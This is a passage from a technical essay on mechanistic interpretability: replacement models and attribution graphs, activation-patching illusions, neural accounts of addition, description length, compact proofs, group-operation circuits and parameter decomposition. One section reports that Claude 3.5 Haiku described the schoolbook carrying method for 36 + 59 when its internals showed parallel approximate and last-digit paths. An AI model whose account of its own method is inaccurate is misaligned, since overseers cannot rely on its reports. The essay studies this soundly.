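Researchers built replacement models for an 18-layer research model, and the largest chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of non-trivial prompts. To close the gap for a particular prompt, they add the difference between each layer's output and its substitute's as a fixed number, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The activations and output then match exactly, but this match is no evidence that the network follows the steps in the graph. If a substitute gives 7 where the layer gives 10, adding 3 corrects the result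 however the substitute reached 7.

The evidence comes from changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, while the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

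The Sacramento result is much better evidence than the drop in the Texas features' activity. Researchers use the first feature's output weights and the second feature's input weights to calculate the direct link between them. If attention stays fixed, those same weights largely determine how suppressing the first feature changes the second, so the predicted effect is almost guaranteed. Effects further along the path can fail to appear, because the graph may have left out other mechanisms or included a chain that the original model doesn't have. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

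Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared its effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. They then made the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Claims about long chains most need testing, and the graphs are therefore least reliable for them.

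The successful case studies were fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often had to push them far beyond their normal values, and tended to report the range of layers with the largest effect. They chose the groups and labels before measuring the results, but the tests still mostly confirm only the direction of an effect. They also can't reveal effects that work by changing attention, because the researchers held attention fixed.

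### Routes that are idle in normal runs

Intervening on the original network avoids the problems of a substitute, but the intervention can itself create the step it seems to reveal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying activations along a chosen direction can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, when the copy has actually switched on a "dormant parallel pathway". In these cases, one part of the direction tracks the feature without affecting the output, and the other is normally inactive but can affect the output.

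Two neurons are enough to produce the effect. Suppose an input x goes directly to the output and also to a neuron p, so that p = x, but p has no connection to the output. A second neuron, q, is 0 on every real input. The output is x + 2q, so changing q would change the output. On real inputs, the output is x and neither neuron contributes to it.

Suppose x = 0 in the base and x = 1 in the source. Copying the activation along the diagonal, the direction halfway between p and q, moves the base from (0, 0) to (½, ½).

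| Intervention on the base | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the diagonal only | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Copying the diagonal gives the source's answer for every pair of x values, so the hypothesis "the diagonal carries x to the output" has an IIA of 100%. Yet copying both neurons, and therefore the diagonal too, does not change the output. Copying the diagonal alone works only because it leaves the component perpendicular to the diagonal unchanged, which forces q to a value it never normally takes.

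Makelov and colleagues looked for the extra evidence that would show a subspace to be the right one, and did not conclude that researchers should give up subspace patching. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the proposed definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the alignments were trained and evaluated.

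A test for disconnected parts could wrongly reject a direction that the network uses. Suppose p = x and q = 0 as before, but the output is p + q and x has no other route to it. Neuron p carries x, yet any change in p splits equally between the sum, p + q, which the output uses, and the difference, p − q, which it ignores. A direction can therefore carry x even if later layers ignore part of it. Copying both neurons distinguishes the two networks, because it changes the output to 1 in this network and leaves it at 0 in the earlier one.

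Parasite features don't need a dormant direction, so a check for unusual activity might miss them. In the example with the false grammar rule, copying both the gender neuron and the verb direction would have revealed the error, because the verb would have stayed the same. This check is harder in a large model because a whole layer also carries information about the rest of the prompt, so the researcher has to isolate the relevant parts before copying them together.

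### What a group of neurons contributes

Ablations can also suggest a false step. When Yavuz zeroed twelve neurons, the answer margin fell by 27%, which could suggest that these neurons retrieve the capital city. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect.

Besides the comparison with random neurons, several other common checks would have missed this mistake. The effects of the selected neurons added up almost perfectly, and the ranking of their subsets by effect stayed nearly the same when Yavuz reworded the questions. The group chosen on the first ten questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. A steady signal that every answer depends on would produce all these results.

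The two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, gave a different result. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activations of the neurons selected by zeroing with values from other questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero, so their activity depended on the question. But this didn't establish that each group was a single, indispensable step. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons selected by patching for each question. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while Llama-3.2-1B needed eight and Gemma-3-1B seven.

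Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer on 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. This happened more often when the model's original margin was small, in 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 compared with 4 of 13 above it, plausibly because many different disturbances can change a close decision. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the work is a single-author preprint on small models, so the pattern needs replication. Researchers who claim that a group of neurons is the only one that matters should therefore also report the margin.

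### How language models add

Addition is a good test of these methods because people can write down several complete algorithms for it. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix. A number's position along the helix gives its size, while its position around it repeats at regular intervals. They propose that the models add using the clock algorithm, which adds angles.

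The sum 36 + 59 can be found by adding angles on circles. On a circle where the numbers repeat every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. A circle that repeats every 100 gives 95 in the same way. If the angle on that circle is slightly off, the circle for the last digit can still distinguish 95 from its neighbours.

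In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, the model has many separate detectors, each responding to a pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a range of values or a last digit. No single detector has to determine the answer. For example, a detector for sums ending in 5 and one for sums between 90 and 99 would together favour 95.

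Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with links between the parts. One path uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. Another uses their last digits. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a sum ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95.

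A feature that applies ReLU to a weighted sum of separate contributions from the two numbers cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step, which explains the table entries. Let g(a, b) be the weighted sum. Then g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4). If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Detecting the sum with such features therefore requires an intermediate step.

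| Account | Steps for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Clock on a helix | Place both numbers on several circles, add the angles, combine the results |
| Bag of heuristics | Let many separate detectors each favour some answers, and choose the answer with the most support |
| Parallel paths | Find that the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, then combine the two |
| Schoolbook method | Add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 |

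Some of the accounts are compatible. The parallel paths account is largely the bag of heuristics with the connections filled in. The helix account mainly describes how the model represents numbers, and a detector for sums ending in 5 could get its information from one of the helix's circles. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as more and less precise versions of the clock method, but some features don't fit, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, which waves can't easily describe.

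If the clock and the memorised table are both meant to describe the same model, they disagree about how it combines the last digits. Turning the first number's position on the circle by a tenth of a full turn wouldn't distinguish them, because it changes a final 6 to a 7, and both then predict that adding a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 6. A better test would be to suppress the part of the model that handles the pair 6 and 9. This should mainly affect sums with those digits if the model uses a table, but many other pairs too if it uses a general rule for adding angles. The result could still be misleading if the neurons that add the angles also specialise in particular pairs.

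Results from different models can't show which account is correct, because each could be true of the models it describes. The three models with a helix could add angles while Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a table.

### What Claude said about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had found the answer. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the attribution graph for the answer had the same approximate and last-digit features as before.

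Here the two accounts do compete, because they concern the same model and the same calculation, but some of the experiments fit both. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. On the parallel-path account, the model combined a new last digit with the old approximate size. The schoolbook method would also give 98, since 9 + 9 is 18 and still carries a 1. In a citation that required adding 36 to 1959, replacing the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which also fits both accounts.

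A sharper test on 36 + 59 would replace that entry with one for 1 and 1. The last digits would then add to 2 with nothing to carry, so the schoolbook method predicts 82. The parallel paths predict 92, because the approximate path still puts the sum near 92.

The best existing evidence against the schoolbook method comes from suppressing features inside the model. In that method, the tens can't be finished until the last digits have been added. But suppressing the last-digit features left the approximate path mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. Suppressing the approximate features for either number weakened that path but did not affect the last-digit path. The graph is incomplete, so a weaker carrying mechanism might exist outside it, but the evidence favours the parallel paths.

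Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns its internal method for adding through the answers it gets right, but learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written. The example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it found the answer. Since this is one example from one model, it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

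### Checks for each proposed step

A description with several steps needs evidence for each of them. These checks cover the ways in which the examples went wrong:

1. Establish where the evidence comes from. If the steps come from a replacement model, test each important one in the original network.
2. Discount any agreement that the method guarantees, such as an output that matches after adding a correction, or a direct effect calculated from the same weights that produce it.
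3. Compare the substitute with the original on rare combinations of inputs, and compare their responses to small changes as well as their outputs.
4. Overwrite the intermediate result without changing what came before it. If the output doesn't respond, the network may be using another route. If the output responds but the description has no such step, the description has skipped one.
5. When a direction seems to carry a variable, copy its parts separately and then together with the rest of the state they belong to. Check whether the intervention creates activations that real inputs never produce.
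6. Replace a component's activation with values from similar inputs, as well as with zeros, and include random components for comparison.
7. Choose interventions for which the rival accounts predict different outputs, as 82 and 92 do for the two methods of addition.
8. Decide on the strength and location of an intervention before looking at its effect. If it works only at several times the normal strength, report that.
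9. Test a model's explanation of its own method in the same way as any other candidate.

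## Comparing the remaining descriptions by length and error

After these checks, a researcher may still have a short description that makes some errors and a longer one that makes fewer. To compare them, the researcher can add the number of bits needed to state each description to the number needed to correct its errors. Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the one with the smallest total.

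### Short and rough, or long and accurate

Suppose a network answers yes or no. Description A takes 200 bits to state and is wrong on 5% of inputs. Description B takes 400 bits and is wrong on 0.5%. Because there are only two possible answers, we can correct an error just by marking the input where it occurs.

An efficient code gives rare events long marks and common events short ones, so an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If a description is wrong on a share p of inputs, the average cost per input is

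H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For A, each error takes 4.32 bits and each correct answer takes 0.07 bits. Over 1,000 inputs, A's 50 errors take 216 bits and its 950 correct answers take 70, for a total of 286 bits. B's five errors take 38 bits and its 995 correct answers take 7, for a total of 45 bits.

| Number of inputs | Total for A | Total for B | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 + 29 = 229 | 400 + 5 = 405 | A |
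| 1,000 | 200 + 286 = 486 | 400 + 45 = 445 | B |
| 10,000 | 200 + 2,864 = 3,064 | 400 + 454 = 854 | B |

B saves about 0.24 bits per input, which offsets its extra 200 bits after about 830 inputs. The number of inputs therefore determines how much accuracy counts relative to length. The number of possible prompts for a language model is practically unlimited, so the researcher has to choose a number of inputs and report it.

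The researcher also has to decide what counts as an error. If only outputs count, input-output equivalent descriptions need the same number of bits for corrections, so the comparison depends only on which is shorter to state. Counting failed interventions as errors makes the comparison more useful. In the counting network for XOR, the claim that h₁ carries a OR b gave the right prediction on all 16 swaps, while the claim that it carries a AND NOT b failed on six. Correcting those six takes 16 × H(6/16), or about 15 bits. The length of a description should also include its alignment map, because otherwise a complicated map could make a wrong algorithm look short.

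### The choice of coding language

The figures of 200 and 400 bits also depend on the language in which we write the descriptions. The two XOR formulas are a small example. Let "x BUT-NOT y" be 1 when x is 1 and y is 0, and count the operations each formula needs:

| Available operations | Not-both formula | One-alone formula |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 5 |
| OR, BUT-NOT | 4 | 3 |

The not-both formula is shorter than the one-alone formula in the first language but longer in the second. In the second language, each intermediate value of the one-alone formula takes one BUT-NOT step, but the not-both formula uses a AND b, which becomes a BUT-NOT (a BUT-NOT b) and takes two.

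A different language can also reverse the results for A and B. Suppose 210 of B's 400 bits describe how to compute a remainder. In a language with a 10-bit command for remainders, B takes only 200 bits and has the lower total even over 100 inputs, at 205 bits to A's 229. If a third language instead had a command that saved A 50 bits, A would have the lower total over 1,000 inputs, at 436 bits to B's 445.

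This effect is limited for general-purpose programming languages. Adding a translator program turns a description in one language into a description in the other, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages can't differ in length by more than the length of a translator. With enough inputs, a lower error rate will save more bits than any translator adds. But if two descriptions have the same error rate, extra inputs don't change the difference in length between them, and that difference may be much smaller than the length of the translator.

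### Turning a description into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn a description into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy, along with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. They judge the description by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and by the length of the proof, which they estimate by counting the program's arithmetic operations rather than bits.

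Two trivial programs are the extreme cases of computing a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and neither requires us to understand the network. One runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. The other always returns 0%, which is valid but useless. A good description should let us prove a high bound with much less work than checking every input.

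The program can use the description's formulas for the parts of the network they cover, but it must assume the most damaging values for everything else. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", in contrast to ablations that substitute zeros or averages.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its method on 151 small transformers, each trained to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92% over all 16.8 million possible lists.

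Their simple description of these networks is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4 on average. In the list 40, 39, 39, 39, for example, the 40 would get 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this description to different degrees. These are some of the results:

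| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |

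The last column gives the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Proofs that use more of the description generally leave fewer of these parameters and take less work.

The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list 12, 30, 51, 20, it checks lists that contain 51, end in 20 and use at most one other number, either 12 or 30. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on all these simpler lists, it is also right on the original. The sub-cubic proofs need less computation because they treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst case for them.

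Assuming the worst about two parts of a network separately can make a proof's bound much weaker. Suppose one part adds 5 to the correct answer's score in case A and 1 in case B, while another adds 1 in case A and 5 in case B. The total is always 6, but a proof that takes each part's minimum separately can guarantee only 1 + 1 = 2. The averaging trick moves the predictable variation in one part into the calculation for the other, which lets the proof guarantee 6 in this example. In the experiment, it raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

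### What the proofs measure

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful descriptions gave tighter bounds. Some of their proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is a close approximation. Bounds were tighter in the networks where the approximation was more accurate. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the approximation accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, so other properties of the networks also mattered.

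Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proving a useful accuracy bound. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices. Simplifying their product leaves a small error, but simplifying each matrix before multiplying leaves several errors, and the proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a correct description of a large network might never lead to a useful proof.

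Proof length also differs from description length, because it measures the work needed to check a claim. "The network copies the largest number" takes very few bits to state but can take much more work to check. A bound concerns only the network's accuracy, but a short proof of it is evidence about the internal steps. Such a proof has to rely on structure in the actual weights, so a description of some other algorithm usually won't help shorten it.

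### The pizza network's middle layer as an integral

The networks in that experiment had no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the 512-neuron MLP of a pizza network, which doubles the angle of the two numbers' midpoint. Zhong and colleagues had earlier checked every input, which was equivalent to a brute-force proof.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mainly responds to one frequency and has its own phase, φ, which shifts its wave. As before, w is the angle that one step covers on the circle. Leaving aside a factor that depends on a − b, the neuron's activation is proportional to max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its effect on the score for answer c is proportional to that activation multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), so the phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the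 circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn, and the right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The neuron's phase sets the point on the curve that determines the rectangle's height, and its weights set the width.

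A few evenly spaced neurons come close to the exact area. When a + b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight neurons give 0.79, 12 give 0.72 and 24 give 0.68.

In the trained network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The researchers then calculated an upper limit on this error without running the network on every pair of inputs. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers. The limit was between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures some of what the layer does, but these limits are far above the actual error because the proof assumes the worst error in every rectangle. The researchers had no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel.

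In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and output. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 10% for 295 of them. The account therefore fits most of these networks but not all.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula, though wrong for this network, explained 98% of the variation in its scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. This is because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the pizza score is zero for every answer, but the extra term favours the correct one. This term makes the total look like a clock score, even though the network still averages its inputs. When the researchers looked only at the part of ReLU that computes absolute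 values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%.

### Three accounts of group multiplication

Proof bounds can also compare descriptions that different researchers have proposed for the same kind of network. One example is networks trained to multiply elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation, written ⋆ here, that combines any two elements into an element of the set, and each element has an inverse that undoes its effect. In the group S₅, the elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and ⋆ means doing one rearrangement after another. The network receives x and y and must output x ⋆ y.

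Chughtai and colleagues (2023) described these networks using matrix representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for x and y, then scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹, where z⁻¹ undoes z. With 5 × 5 permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started, which is 5 when z is correct and at most 3 otherwise. The networks use smaller matrices in the same way.

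Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same networks but described them using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 2 to place 4 form a coset. On their account, each neuron has its own coset. The neuron's inputs from x and y cancel when x ⋆ y is in that coset. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and favours answers outside the coset. Together, many neurons can narrow the possible answers down to one.

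Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked more closely at how the neurons work together. One representation of S₅ uses 4 × 4 matrices, which rearrange five evenly spaced vectors just as the group's elements rearrange the five objects. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation. They found at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, (b, b′), so the smallest complete circuit of this kind has 25 neurons.

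Let r = x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, which leaves every object in place only if z is the correct answer. Up to scaling, the score for z is

−Σ (b · rb′) × max(0, v · b − v · b′)

The sum runs over all pairs, rb′ is the vector to which r moves b′, and v is a fixed vector that all the pairs share. If the five vectors have length 1, the product b · rb′ is 1 when rb′ is b and −¼ when it is any other vector. The formula favours the correct answer for the following reasons:

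1. If b and b′ are the same vector, the second factor is 0, so the pair adds nothing.
2. If z is correct, r moves nothing. Every remaining pair has a product of −¼ and adds ¼ of its second factor to the score.
3. If z is wrong, r moves some vector b′ onto a different vector b. That pair now has a product of 1, so it subtracts its whole second factor from the score.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the ρ-set form exactly when they fit both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both earlier teams had therefore found a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons produce an answer together.

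The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, even though their matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

### Testing the accounts with proof bounds

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and turned descriptions of them into proofs of lower bounds on their accuracy. Each proof constructs an idealised network that follows the description exactly and calculates a lower limit on the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. It then limits how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. The accuracy bound is the share of the 14,400 input pairs for which this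 holds.

| Proof | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |

The ρ-set proof is faster because the score in the idealised network depends only on r, so one run of that network determines the margin for every input pair.

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many didn't fit their description, either because the vector v varied between pairs or because some pairs had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers looked for these problems after seeing the poor bounds, but anyone can check for them in the weights. The failures were useful because they showed differences between the networks that the earlier accounts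 would have missed, since all 100 networks had the two properties from those accounts.

The coset proof's 0% is weak evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal description into a proof, and they acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so. They wrote the proofs for both their own account and its rival, so the results also depend on how well they translated each one. The 0% does show that the coset account, as they formalised it, leaves too much unspecified to guarantee any accuracy. For example, it requires a neuron's inputs to cancel inside its block, but many different weights would do this, and some would also make the inputs nearly cancel outside it. The matrix account has a different gap, because it doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

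Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results consistent with the coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using cosets in the proposed way, the results were again consistent with that account. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence in this case, much weaker than a tight bound from a short proof.

### Looking for short descriptions in the weights

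So far, someone had to propose a description before anyone could measure it. Parameter decomposition is a way to search for short descriptions directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits a network's weights into components that meet three criteria:

- *Faithfulness:* the components add up to the original weights.
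- *Minimality:* each input needs as few components as possible.
- *Simplicity:* each component does as little as possible, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank and it spans few layers.

A neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, as Braun and colleagues point out, but much longer than necessary. Splitting the weights another way can give a shorter description. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of one matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the network's inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input needs only one of these matrices, because the other maps it to zero. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would require both parts for each of these inputs. But if the inputs are multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the split into columns is shorter. The best decomposition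 therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of those, or about 2%, for each token.

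A low count can be misleading, because even a useless decomposition can achieve the lowest possible count. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a separate component for each training input, with each component producing the right output for its input alone. Each input then needs just one component, and the outputs match perfectly, but the result is only a lookup table. Stating all the components would take an extremely large number of bits, which the count per input doesn't include.

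To rule out such tables, the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, requires that removing any combination of the unneeded components, wholly or partly, leave the output unchanged. A lookup table fails because leaving in some of the components for other inputs would change the output. Components that cancel each other out, like v and w in the network with output u + v − w, both count as needed because removing only one of them changes the output. An earlier version, also from 2025, tested random combinations, and the 2026 method also searches for the most damaging ones.

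The result passes this test only in part. The model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 2.71 originally, 2.72 with all the subcomponents and 2.94 with only those judged necessary for each token. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal would harm the predictions. They measured the change in the predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations changes the output drastically.

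Complete robustness may not be the right goal, because a thorough search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts of the network that hardly matter. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest accepting a much shorter description if it fails only for combinations nobody is likely to try. This is the same trade-off as between A and B, except that the errors concern interventions.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) applies parameter decomposition only to the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of inputs, which requires much less computing power. This could make parameter decomposition practical for comparing descriptions of a single behaviour, but the result would depend even more on the choice of inputs.

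Bushnaq and colleagues are also unsure whether they are minimising the right length. They want a short description of the network's computation, but their method finds a short description of the weights the network uses on each input. They treat the length of the weight description as a proxy for the length of the computation's description, and say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

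### When the shorter description is wrong

One of the two main objections to choosing by length is that several descriptions may tie for shortest. In the exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues, very few networks had just one minimal mapping. Counting bits would break some of these ties, but often by a margin so small that using another coding language could reverse it.

The other, more serious objection is that a network need not use the shortest method. The difference network for XOR has six non-zero weights and biases, while the counting network has seven because h₂ has a bias of −1. That doesn't make the one-alone formula true of the counting network. Similarly, the schoolbook method of addition is short and always correct, but evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using a messier combination of parallel paths.

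The pizza network is a harder case because the clock formula is shorter and fits the final scores better. Anyone who compared formulas only by length and output error would choose the clock formula, but the better description has to include the averaging, the integral and the correction from the weaker responses.

One reply is that these examples count only errors in outputs. If failed interventions also count, a description of the wrong steps needs more corrections with every swap it gets wrong. In the counting network, the 15 bits needed to correct six failed swaps would outweigh the saving from one or two fewer operations in most reasonable codes. This reply works only if the tests include interventions for which the rival descriptions predict different results. Another reply is to use compact proofs, because a description of the wrong mechanism will seldom shorten a proof about the actual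 weights. However, compact proofs have worked only for small networks so far.

A third reply is that simplicity should be one consideration among several. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess explanations by their accuracy, simplicity and precision, among other virtues, and by whether they are causal and mechanistic, meaning that they set out the steps that produce the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that compact proofs reward many of these virtues together. The method directly favours accuracy and simplicity, precise explanations allow tighter bounds, and a useful bound generally requires a causal and mechanistic explanation.

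A list of virtues is no guide to how much of one is worth giving up for another. This hardly matters for the group networks, because the ρ-set account is more precise than its rivals, gives better bounds and explains which representations the networks prefer. For the pizza network, the choice depends on the purpose. The clock formula is enough for predicting the scores, but editing the middle layer requires the longer account.

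## What to do when several descriptions remain

Two descriptions can pass the same interventions and need about the same number of bits. What to do next depends on why they tie.

### Three reasons for a tie

| Reason | What would point to it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The tests were too weak | The descriptions predict different results for an intervention that nobody has run, or has run only a few times | Run it, or run it more often |
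| The network runs several mechanisms | Both are active in normal runs, and the answer survives the loss of either one but not of both | Describe both and how they combine |
| No further fact decides | An argument shows that the descriptions agree on every internal state and every possible intervention | Report what they share and use either |

Researchers can estimate how weak a test is using D*, a quantity that He and colleagues define. It is the average evidence that one trial gives against the nearest mechanism that would make a claim false, when trials are divided among the available experiments in the best way. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

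For an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. Suppose description A predicts that a swap will produce "yes" 90% of the time:

- If description B predicts 50%, each swap gives 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 units of evidence for A when A is right. The minimum is about 8 swaps.
- If B predicts 80%, each swap gives about 0.037 units, and the minimum is about 82 swaps.
- If B also predicts 90%, the evidence is zero, and more swaps of this kind are pointless.

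In practice, He and colleagues needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of trials to test claims about circuits in a recurrent network and six GPT-2 models.

A D* of zero may be due more to the experiment than to the network. In one example, recordings leave out two units of a five-unit network and depend only on the product of those units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recordings are. Setting one of the two units to a chosen value distinguishes the two cases. A researcher should consider other kinds of access to the network, such as interventions, before concluding that nothing could decide between two descriptions.

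*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination, which need different remedies. In underspecification, many explanations fit because the data constrain them too little, and the paper's remedy is to restrict which explanations are admissible. More targeted intervention is the remedy for overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour.

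If a network uses both of the proposed mechanisms, choosing one of them would be a mistake. A researcher can start testing for this by removing the two pathways one at a time and then together. Self-repair, in which one pathway takes over only after the other is removed, can give the same results, so the researcher also has to check that both pathways contribute in normal runs. Another sign of a mixture is that the balance between the mechanisms shifts with the input, as it did when language models retrieved words from long lists.

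Showing that no test can separate two descriptions takes an argument that covers all possible tests, such as a one-to-one translation between the descriptions. Failing to find a test that separates them doesn't show that none exists.

### Underdetermination in physics

Classical mechanics has a well-known pair of descriptions with the same predictions. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting position:

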